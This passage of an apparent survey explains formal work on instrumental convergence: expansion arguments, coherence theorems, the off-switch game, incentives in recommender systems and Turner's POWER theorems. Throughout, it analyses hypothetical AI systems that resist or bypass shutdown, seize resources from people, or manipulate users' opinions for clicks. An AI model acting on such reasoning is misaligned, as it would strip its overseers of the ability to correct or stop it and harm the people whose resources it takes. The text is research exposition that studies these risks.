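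Bostrom expects resources to become much easier to acquire once an agent can build self-replicating space probes, because a single successful probe could start the settlement of much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the distant resources to protect it. He also argues that discounting the future at a steady rate wouldn't make such an agent stop expanding once it had started. Suppose launching a probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings in 3 units a century later, and the agent values a unit next century at half a unit now. Launching gains 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Discounting makes the return from a launch in a million years worth almost nothing today, but it reduces the value of the resources used by the same factor, so the launch is still worth making. If the agent valued a unit next century at only a quarter of a unit now, each launch would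 lose 0.25 and it would never begin.

### More influence or better choices

Resources and survival increase an agent's influence directly, because they let it bring about lotteries it otherwise couldn't. Cognitive enhancement and efficiency mainly make optimisation easier, by helping the agent find the best of the lotteries it can already bring about. In the one-or-three example, keeping the choice was worth 1/2 to an agent that picks blindly and 3/4 to one that picks the best, so choosing well adds 1/4 without adding any new outcomes.

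A fourth outcome to choose from would help the agent that picks the best one, but not the agent that picks blindly. Influence and the ability to choose well therefore each make the other more valuable to an agent.

Technology can both widen the range of outcomes an agent can bring about and help it choose among them. A new material lets an agent build things that nobody could build before, while a faster algorithm helps it search through its plans. Efficiency can also increase influence indirectly, since an agent that does the same work with half the energy can use the rest for something else. Preserving a goal keeps the agent's later choices directed at what it wants now, but doesn't widen the range of outcomes.

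### Paperclips and the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known illustration of the thesis, which Bostrom has used since 2003, is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth, including its people, and then much of the universe into paperclips and paperclip factories. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested a similar story about an AI whose task is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. It takes over the planet's resources to build computers.

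The paperclip story assumes that the AI's goal is unbounded, meaning that it always values another paperclip, however many it has. More matter is therefore always useful to it. The AI must also gain more from collecting that matter than it gives up to do so. Bostrom meets this condition with probes that take few resources to build.

The AI must also have no competing values, or only weak ones. Suppose a person's body, and the land and energy that keep the person alive, would make a million paperclips. The AI leaves the person alone if it values their survival as much as two million paperclips, but not if it values their survival as much as half a million. So an AI that cares about people a little may still not leave them alone.

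Minsky's story has a bounded goal, because adding computers doesn't improve a finished proof. The AI needs another reason to expand, such as too little computing power to find the proof. The Riemann hypothesis is still unproven, so nobody knows whether a proof would require a planet's worth of computers.

An agent with a bounded goal might also keep expanding after it has met the goal, to make sure it has succeeded. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. It makes them and keeps checking them, because there is always some chance that it has miscounted. Suppose success has a utility of 1, the agent is 99% sure it has succeeded, and each check cuts the remaining chance of failure by a factor of ten, since the agent can fix any error it finds. The first check adds 0.009 to its expected utility, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If checking takes nothing away from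 anything else the agent values, it never stops. If each check uses resources that could have added 0.001 to its utility in some other way, it stops after one. An agent with a bounded goal therefore expands without limit only if expanding sacrifices almost nothing else it values, and even a weak competing value can stop it.

Both stories also assume that seizing resources is the agent's best plan, not just better than doing nothing. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, explains the difference with plane tickets to San Francisco. A $20,000 ticket and a $400 ticket will both get you there, so you have no reason to buy the expensive one. Arbital estimates that an unopposed paperclip maximiser could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by spreading as far as possible and converting everything it reached. Trading with people and respecting their property would have to produce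 more paperclips than that to be its best plan.

An AI that people could still defeat might do best by cooperating with them. Bostrom warns against relying on that cooperation. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi may help people while that gets it more digits, then destroy them once it expects to get more that way.

### Money pumps

Omohundro and Bostrom both assume agents that at least approximately maximise expected utility. Omohundro argued that any other agent has "vulnerabilities", situations in which it uses up resources and gets nothing it values in return. In his example, someone prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. If they start in Palo Alto and pay $1 for each move to a place they prefer, after three moves they are back in Palo Alto with $3 less.

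1. They pay $1 to move from Palo Alto to San Francisco.
2. They pay $1 to move from San Francisco to Berkeley.
3. They pay $1 to move from Berkeley back to Palo Alto.

They are now $3 poorer, back where they started and willing to repeat the circuit. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function over the three cities fits these preferences, because Palo Alto would need a higher utility than itself.

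Avoiding circles isn't enough to make someone an expected-utility maximiser, however. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
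- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of some third lottery.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

Their theorem doesn't mention money pumps. To complete Omohundro's argument, someone would have to show that an agent violating any of these conditions is open to exploitation. Nobody has shown this for continuity. Someone who would pay a penny to avoid any chance of a disaster, whether it is one in ten or one in a trillion, violates continuity. But they don't suffer a sure loss, because each penny buys a lower chance of something they dread.

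Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, focuses on completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might prefer neither, even when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the dollar would make them prefer the egg, so they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. They might then swap the egg and the dollar for the album, swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This policy never makes them act against a preference, so they can avoid exploitation without complete preferences.

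A commenter on Thornley's post gave a short proof that an agent nobody can money-pump has no circular preferences, and argued that this deserves to be called a coherence theorem. The proof assumes that the agent can put a price on every swap, which is close to assuming completeness. The two agreed that such theorems alone can't show that AI is dangerous, and that it takes a separate argument to show that AI systems will have goals at all.

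Even a real vulnerability may not be worth removing. Bostrom argues that inconsistent beliefs do little harm to an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet. Company boards that vote by majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even when no member has circular preferences, and companies still function. Removing circular preferences also has a drawback by the agent's own standards. If a machine with such preferences builds a successor without them, the successor will sometimes pay for a swap that the original machine considers a change for the worse.

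A different problem is that maximising expected utility rules out no behaviour unless we limit what the utility function can be about. Perhaps the traveller enjoys the drive and thinks three trips are well worth $3. For any behaviour, there is a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. An agent with the right utility function could even maximise it by sitting still while someone unplugs it. Predicting that an agent will seek influence therefore requires some assumption about its goals. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) assumes that an agent's values depend only on the state of the world at some final time.

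A weaker claim survives, that capable systems will probably resemble expected-utility maximisers more closely in common situations than in rare ones, because developers and competitors have reasons to find and remove the kinds of waste that AI systems often run into. This may be enough to support some of the drives. The chess robot resists unplugging because it prefers winning more games to winning fewer and understands what the plug does. It doesn't need complete preferences about everything else. But if it also cared about leaving people in control, and had a preferential gap between that and winning more games, the argument wouldn't show whether it would resist.

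## 2015 to 2021: first models of resources, off switches and control incentives

Omohundro and Bostrom argued in words, which made it hard to see exactly what their conclusions depended on. Between 2015 and 2021, researchers built small mathematical models of three concerns: that an AI might take resources, resist shutdown, or change people to suit its goal. All three models assume an agent that maximises expected utility, and each also limits what the agent's utility can depend on.

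### Resources in a region the agent doesn't care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a model to check one objection to Omohundro's resource drive, which was that a powerful AI with no interest in people would leave them alone. The physicist Frank Tipler, for instance, had argued that resources are too abundant for such an AI to compete for ours.

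The model's world consists of separate regions, each with a state that can change at every step. The agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Its actions can use up resources, produce new ones or change the region's state. Resources can include energy, matter, technologies and the means to reach distant regions. The agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region, and each term depends only on that region's final state. The agent is indifferent to a region if the region's term is the same for every final state.

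Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a world made of bits. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a bit.

Suppose there are two regions with two bits each, and the agent has two steps and no energy to start with. One region is the agent's workshop, which starts with a 1 and a 0, and the agent gets 1 unit of utility for every 1 there. The other is a village where people live, which starts with two 1s, and the agent is indifferent to it.

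| Plan | Workshop at the end | Village at the end | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Burn the workshop's 1, then flip its 0 | burnt, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Burn a village bit, then flip the workshop's 0 | 1, 1 | burnt, 1 | 2 |

The agent burns a village bit because that is the only way to get a second 1 without giving up the first. It burns only one bit because the workshop has only one 0 to flip. If the rest of the world had at least as many 0s as the village has bits, and the agent had enough time, every optimal plan would burn all or all but one of the village's bits.

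The general theorems use the idea of a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that returns whatever resources it borrows and adds at least one new resource. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example, but their formal definition requires every step to return what it uses, so the panels would qualify only if they replaced the resources they took within one step.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and the plan borrows only resources that the agent would otherwise leave idle. Then at least one optimal plan takes something from the region. If the new resources also let the agent do better elsewhere, every optimal plan takes something from the region, because the agent gains elsewhere and can't lose anything in a region whose state makes no difference to it.

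### What would make it leave the region alone

Suppose the agent cares about the village and values each 1 there at w. Burning one loses w and gains 1 in the workshop, so the agent will burn a bit if w is below 1 and leave the village alone if w is above 1. The corresponding theorem covers fewer cases, because its guarantee that the agent will take something applies only if the gain elsewhere exceeds the largest difference that the region's state could make. Here that difference is 2w, so the guarantee holds only for w below 1/2.

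An agent that cares about a region may still change it against its inhabitants' wishes. Suppose the village has a 1 and a 0, the people like it that way, and w is 2. The agent's best plan is to burn the workshop's 0 and use the energy to turn the village's 0 into a 1.

The agent would also leave the region alone if taking its resources used up more than they provided. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would protect the Earth, where each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in living matter. Richer resources elsewhere wouldn't give the agent a reason to spare the Earth, because it could take both. It would trade with people only while it gained more from trade than from force.

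Those energy figures show that there are resources to take, but not how hard it would be to take them from people who resist. In the model, people can affect the agent only through what their own region yields. They can't attack it in another region, because regions interact only through the pool of resources. The agent also stands outside the world it acts on and always finds the best plan, however hard the search. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge these simplifications and add that the model can represent the agent's death only crudely, for example as a state in which its actions stop having any effect.

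Tarsney objects that results based on such specific rules about regions and resources give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. The theorems also don't establish how many goals give no weight to what happens where people live, only what follows if an agent has such a goal and can take resources without using up many of its own.

### The off-switch game

The agent in the bit world knows exactly what it values. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a machine that tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what the person wants. When considering an action, the machine can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

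Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Only the person knows which. Switching the machine off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the amount by which waiting beats the better of the other two choices. If U is the value of the action and the person always decides correctly,

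Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }.

The first term is the benefit the machine would lose by switching itself off, which is 6 in the example. The second is the harm it would do by acting at once, which is 8. Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse. If the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly better. Even if the machine put the probability of +10 at 0.99, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9.

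Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which had a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, the machine in this game has a reason to keep its switch working. A person who reaches for the switch gives the machine evidence about its own goal, whereas the chess robot would learn nothing about how to win at chess from someone's wish to unplug it.

Keeping the switch also gives the machine more influence, in the sense that it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. On its own, it can only act or not act, but by waiting it can also bring about a 60% chance of +10 and a 40% chance of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning "exactly analogous" to Good's theorem about free information.

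### People who make mistakes

For waiting to be the best choice, the person's decision has to depend on whether the action is good. If lightning struck the switch half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth −1. If the person instead makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 14e. It is then the best choice as long as the person is wrong less than about 43% of the time.

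When a machine is confident that its action is good, far less human error is enough to make asking worse than acting. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for a woman called Alice. It believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking.

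Good's theorem still holds here, because obeying someone is different from learning from them. An assistant that hears Alice's answer and then decides for itself can't expect to do worse than one that doesn't ask. But if her answers are misleading 2% of the time, it would book regardless of what she said. Listening is then worth 40, the same as not asking, and obeying is worth about 39.7.

Sometimes it is right for a machine not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which had better not let the toddler switch it off. For machines whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a formula that balances the two considerations:

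Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, and π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the action's value. The incentive to wait therefore grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions track the action's value. The last term is what the machine would lose if the same number of corrections came at random, where a correction is any decision that overrules the machine's best guess.

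Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine that has no idea what people want can't tell which action to propose. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, machines were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence they had. Making them more uncertain than that strengthened the incentive to wait but made them less useful, and the loss grew with the number of available actions.

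### Machines that are wrong about people

The theorem assumes that the machine gives some probability to the action's true value. Suppose a programming error makes the machine count the −20 outcome as +20. It then believes the action is good in either case, and expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 from acting at once. It has nothing to learn by waiting, and would attribute any attempt to stop it to human error.

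Carey (2017) made this reply in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, using a slightly different game. An AI can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows which and advises the AI. There is a 10% chance that the AI's reward function has a sign error that makes it count the −50 outcome as +54. An AI with this error expects at least 2 from the risky action whatever the person advises, so it always takes the risky action.

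The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the average. The person can't get more than 2 in any other case, so the average is negative whatever advice they give. Letting the person order a shutdown partway through the risky action doesn't help, because the faulty AI ignores the order.

Carey then considers an AI with a built-in rule to obey any shutdown order. The person can now advise the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else. This strategy gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty AI can reach the risky outcome without passing through the point where the person can intervene, it does.

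Rewarding the AI for shutting down also fails. If the reward is large, even an AI that is working correctly goes straight to the switch and does nothing useful. If the reward exactly equals what the AI expects to lose by shutting down, the AI is indifferent, and a trivial gain is then enough to make it avoid the switch. For example, it might find another use for the switch's parts.

Carey's reply doesn't refute the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who had listed errors in the machine's model as a subject for future work, but it considerably weakens the practical case. People want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong with the machine, and an error in its model of what humans want is one of the most likely faults. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, together with an AI that has no incentive to remove or evade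 it.

A machine with the right goal and a human partner who makes no mistakes may still have reason to bypass its off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which each has information the other lacks. A person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the machine knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the payoff from running the code in each.

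| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair can average (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The machine acts alone because the person can't see which kind of code it has, not because it is overruling their judgement. The obvious remedy is to let it tell them. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. Partial remedies are less reliable, and giving the person more information can make the machine defer less.

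### Control incentives and the recommender system

Resources and off switches are fairly obvious things to want control over, but in a complicated system it may be harder to see which parts an agent would benefit from influencing. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to find those parts from a diagram of cause and effect.

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, a utility node for something the agent is trying to maximise, and every other node for a feature of the world. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe when it chooses.

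Everitt and colleagues use the example of a system that recommends posts and tries to maximise clicks. The user's original opinions affect the system's model of the user, which it consults when it chooses posts. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and both the posts and the later opinions affect clicks. One route through the diagram is therefore

choice of posts → later opinions → clicks.

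An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its decision affects its utility through that variable. The formal test starts from an optimal policy and changes only the variable, giving it the value it would have had under some other decision while leaving the direct effects of the original decision in place. There is a control incentive if this changes expected utility for every optimal policy.

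Suppose the system chooses between calm posts, which leave a user's opinions as they were, and heated posts, which harden them. These click rates are invented:

| | User with original opinions | User with hardened opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 40% | 20% |
| Heated posts | 30% | 60% |

Calm posts get a click rate of 40% and heated posts get 60%, so the system shows heated ones. The test for a control incentive keeps the heated posts but gives the user the opinions they would have had after calm ones. The click rate falls to 30%, so the system has a control incentive on the user's opinions. When the user's opinions stay the same, heated posts get fewer clicks than calm ones, so the system shows them only because they change the user's opinions.

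Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram alone can rule out such incentives. A control incentive on a variable is possible if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to a utility node. Even with such a path, the actual numbers may not produce an incentive. If every click rate in the table were 50%, for example, the system would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions.

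The path has to start at the decision. The system would benefit if it could choose the user's original opinions, but no post it shows now can change them. Everitt and colleagues say that such a variable has "value of control" but no control incentive.

### Removing the path

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. No arrow then leads from the user's later opinions to the system's utility, so by the criterion the system has no incentive to influence those opinions. In the example, the system compares predicted click rates of 40% and 30% and shows calm posts.

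The prediction must be about the original user. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers usually train such models on past clicks, some of which come from people whose opinions had already changed. A model trained on users with hardened opinions would predict 60% for heated posts, and the system would choose them again, even though the diagram shows no path through later opinions. Everitt and colleagues had warned about this and suggested training the model on posts that users see one at a time.

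The same method can compare ways of training an AI. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise its total reward over many steps, each action can affect every later state and so every later reward. The agent therefore has a control incentive on every later state. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval. By the path criterion, an agent trained this way has a control incentive on the present state but not on later ones.

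Removing a control incentive doesn't stop an agent from affecting the variable. A recommender that ignores users' later opinions may still change those opinions by accident. For this reason, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines incentives to influence people more broadly, to include some effects that Everitt and colleagues would class as side effects.

A control incentive also needn't be the reason for what the agent does. Suppose heated posts would get a 60% click rate from users with their original opinions but only 50% once those opinions harden, and calm posts get 40%. The system still shows heated posts, and it still has a control incentive on opinions because the change in opinions affects its clicks, even though the change now reduces them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives from intentions on these grounds,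 since an intention concerns why the agent chose its policy.

Everitt and colleagues note that their method needs a correct causal diagram and can't compare the strength of different incentives. An effect worth a thousandth of a click counts the same as one worth half of all clicks. Their results also cover only a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

### Three ideas of influence

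The off-switch game has the same kind of path. The machine's decision affects whether the switch works, which affects whether the action goes ahead and so the machine's utility. In the example with +10 and −20, waiting with a broken switch would be worth −2 instead of 6, so the machine has a control incentive on the switch. It acts on that incentive by keeping the switch working, while Omohundro's chess robot, which also has a control incentive on its switch, disables it. We can infer from a control incentive that a variable matters to the agent, but not what the agent would do with it.

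Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat influence as the set of plans that an agent's resources make possible. An extra resource only adds plans, so no goal favours giving it up. In the one-or-three example, an agent either fixes outcome A now or keeps the choice among B, C and D. Their model matches the version in which A also stays available later.

In the off-switch game, an agent can influence outcomes through someone else's decision. Suppose the agent doesn't know how much it values the outcomes, but a friend does. Guessing among B, C and D is worth 1/2 to the agent on average, but letting the friend pick is worth 3/4. The agent benefits from giving up the final decision, provided the friend knows its goal and wants to serve it.

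In a causal influence diagram, influence is always over a particular variable. A path runs from the agent's first choice, through its later options, to the outcome. The path exists for every goal the agent might have, including the quarter of goals that A serves best. The diagram therefore shows that later options can matter to the agent, but not how many goals would be better served by keeping them.

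## 2019 to 2021: counting the goals that favour keeping options open

Turner and colleagues found a way to count how many goals favour keeping options open. They fixed an environment and worked out which moves are best for most of the goals an agent could have in it. Some AI researchers had dismissed worries about power-seeking machines, saying they came from imagining machines as people. The agents in this model have no human instincts, so if most goals favour keeping options open, the environment must be the reason.

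### The example as a decision process

A Markov decision process models an environment as a set of states, actions that lead from state to state, and a reward for each state. The next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The agent can always see which state it is in.

The one-or-three example becomes a process with six states. From the start state, the agent can shut itself down (outcome A) or move to a hub. From the hub, it can move to B, C or D. A, B, C and D each last forever, and the agent can't return to the start state or the hub after leaving it.

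The agent maximises its total reward over time, but a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is the discount rate. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. The agent is far-sighted when γ is near 1 and gives little weight to rewards beyond the next step when γ is near 0.

A policy's visit distribution is the total discounted time the agent spends in each state. The table shows two such distributions for γ = 0.9.

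| Policy | Start | Shutdown (A) | Hub | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the hub, then C | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 10, or 1/(1 − γ) in general. Dividing a row by its total gives a probability distribution, so a visit distribution is a lottery over states multiplied by that total. The value of a policy is the sum of each entry times the reward for that state, just as with expected utility. The agent's influence in a state s is therefore the set of visit distributions available from s, written F(s).

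Suppose the agent's goal gives A 0.6, B 0.2, C 0.9 and D 0.5, as in one of the earlier draws, and gives the hub 0.2. Every policy visits the start once, so we can ignore its reward. Shutting down yields 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, and going to C yields 0.9 × 0.2 + 8.1 × 0.9 = 7.47, so the agent goes to the hub. If γ were 0.1, shutting down would yield about 0.07 and going to C about 0.03, so the agent would shut down. The next step's reward would then carry nearly all the weight, and shutdown has a higher reward than the hub.

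### POWER

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent can do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. They write the defined quantity in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

- V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward that any policy can get, starting from s, for a particular reward function R.
- R(s) is the reward for being in s at the outset. The agent gets it whatever it does, so the formula subtracts it.
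- E averages the result over a distribution of reward functions.
- (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average per step. The discounted steps after the first have a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which is γ/(1 − γ). Without this factor, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

For shutdown, V* is R(A)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(A) leaves R(A) × γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R(A). If every reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, R(A) averages 1/2. The same steps for the hub give the highest reward among B, C and D, which averages 3/4. These are the two figures from the original example, and here they hold for any discount rate between 0 and 1.

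The POWER of the start state depends on the discount rate, γ. An agent that cares only about the next step chooses between the rewards of shutdown and the hub, and the better of two draws averages 2/3. As γ approaches 1, the agent in effect chooses among all four final outcomes, so POWER rises towards 4/5.

POWER can also reflect influence that empowerment, the earlier information-based measure, does not. Suppose an agent enters a building, spends one step in one of two rooms, and then stays in one of two gardens forever. In the first building each room leads to a different garden, while in the second each room leads to both, so the agent can choose the room and the garden separately. Empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings, whether measured over one step or two, because the agent can reach two places in each case. With γ = 1/2 and uniform rewards, POWER on arrival is about 0.62 in the first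 building and 0.67 in the second.

Oddly, POWER counts policies nobody could find. For example, some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, so by this definition anyone who can buy a ticket has a good chance of winning. Turner and colleagues suggest a variant for limited agents that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

### Permuting the rewards

The figures of 1/2 and 3/4 come from a particular distribution of goals. If we knew the agent valued only being shut down, shutdown would have more POWER than the hub. The 2019 versions of the theorems assumed that the reward for each state was drawn independently from the same distribution, which poorly describes most goals anyone would give a machine. By 2021 Turner and colleagues had replaced this assumption with a way of counting that can start from any goal.

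The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions produced by assigning its rewards to the states in every possible order. If the rewards for the four final outcomes are 9, 5, 3 and 1, they can be assigned to A, B, C and D in 24 orders. A far-sighted agent shuts down only if A gets the 9, which happens in 6 of the orders. In the other 18, it goes to the hub. The rewards for the start and the hub make no difference to such an agent, because it spends only one step in each. If we permute the rewards of all six states, the agent goes to the hub in 540 of the 720 orders, which is the same share, three quarters.

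A simple swap explains why the hub can't lose this count.

1. Take an order that favours shutdown, such as 9 for A, 5 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D.
2. Swap the rewards for A and B. B now has the 9, so the new order favours the hub.
3. Two different orders are still different after the swap, so at least as many orders favour the hub as favour shutdown.

Swapping A with C or D also produces an order that favours the hub. Each order that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour the hub, so the hub is favoured in 3/4 of all orders.

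To turn this into a general definition, let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the agent's goal, such as the POWER of two states. Turner and colleagues write

f₁ ≥most f₂

if, in every orbit, at least as many members make f₁ larger as make f₂ larger. "Most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech, because it allows an exact tie and ignores indifferent goals. If three of the final outcomes are worth 1 and the other is worth 0, there are four ways to arrange them. A far-sighted agent strictly prefers the hub in one of these and is indifferent in the other three.

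Permutations can be used to define "most goals" because every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit. A result that holds in every orbit holds whichever orbit the agent's goal comes from, without requiring a distribution over all possible goals. The same method works for beliefs about goals. If someone is confident that an agent wants to be shut down, at least half of the ways of reassigning that confidence to other states would favour the hub or be neutral.

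The method gives every member of an orbit the same weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

### The two theorems

Unlike the basic inequality, the theorems can compare sets of options that don't overlap. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available from s′ into one available from s. When checking this, we can ignore any visit distribution from s′ that isn't uniquely best for any goal.

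**States with more options tend to have more power.** If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then for every discount rate from 0 to 1,

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).

**Actions that preserve options tend to be optimal.** Suppose the visit distributions available after action a contain a copy of those available after action a′, and that the agent can reach the states on either side only by taking a or a′ now. Then for every discount rate from 0 to 1,

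P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal).

Both theorems have a strict form, in which the reverse inequality fails if the larger set also has an option that has no counterpart in the smaller one and is uniquely best for some goal. Turner and colleagues suggest, for example, that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase at the start, because breaking it would permanently reduce what the robot can do.

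The one-or-three process doesn't meet the strict requirement for a copy, because the agent reaches shutdown in one step but needs two to reach B, C or D. Relabelling the states can't change this difference in timing, but we can remove it by adding a "powering down" state that the agent passes through on its way to shutdown. Swapping this state with the hub, and A with B, then turns the shutdown route into the route to B. The hub side now contains a copy of the shutdown side plus two more routes, so both theorems apply at every discount rate.

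For an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, the timing doesn't matter. Turner and colleagues prove a separate theorem for this case, which compares only the long-run patterns that the agent can settle into. The theorem covers the original process without the extra state, and it implies that such agents tend not to end up in any particular state if they could stay in others instead.

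This is the basis for their conclusion about shutdown. A robot that idles in the middle of a room may leave later, so the theorem implies only that the robot tends not to stay there forever. A robot cannot leave shutdown, so one that tends not to end up there must avoid entering it. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while survival leads to thousands of possible long-run patterns. Avoiding the ghost is therefore best for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

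### Patience and detours

The preference for the hub weakens as the agent becomes less patient. After multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ, shutting down is worth R(A) and going to the hub is worth

(1 − γ) × R(hub) + γ × (the best of B, C and D).

With independent uniform rewards, the probability that R(A) is lower than this is simply its average value:

(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

This is 0.725 for γ = 0.9 and 0.525 for γ = 0.1. It approaches 1/2 as γ falls towards 0, because the agent is then comparing one immediate random reward with another.

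The even odds depend on the hub's reward being drawn like the others. If the hub is instead worth 0 under every goal, the probability that a goal favours the hub is 3γ/4, so most goals favour shutdown when γ is below 2/3. Keeping options open delays the final reward, and an impatient agent can lose more from the delay than it gains from the extra options.

A state with more POWER also isn't always the one most goals favour. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which two available next states have POWER 3/4 and 2/3, but only a third of goals favour the first. Three rooms in a one-way row produce the same figures. The agent can stay in any room it reaches, and from the start it can enter either the first room or the second. Entering the first keeps all three rooms available, while entering the second gives up the first. A far-sighted agent still enters the first room only if it likes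 that room best, because otherwise the first room is a detour on the way to the one it prefers.

The theorem about actions avoids this problem by requiring a fork, where the agent can reach each set of options only through that set's own branch. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common in environments with irreversible actions. Shutdown is an obvious example, but many ways of acquiring money or influence are not forks, because an agent can often pursue its goal directly and get the money or influence later if it needs to.

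### What the theorems leave out

The theorems concern optimal policies, which real agents rarely find. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later proved similar results for many agents that don't choose optimally. The original theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, whereas a robot with a camera can't see behind a door.

Chance can break the symmetry that the theorems need. Suppose that each route out of the hub fails 10% of the time and leaves the agent in a fifth outcome, E. Shutdown is still certain, and relabelling outcomes can't turn a certain outcome into a 90:10 lottery, so none of the three theorems applies. But the probability that a far-sighted agent with uniform rewards favours the hub falls only slightly, from 3/4 to 0.9 × 3/4 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.725. Turner and colleagues left such near-symmetries to future work.

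The theorems also don't show that an agent will gather resources or take control from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They add that they don't yet understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

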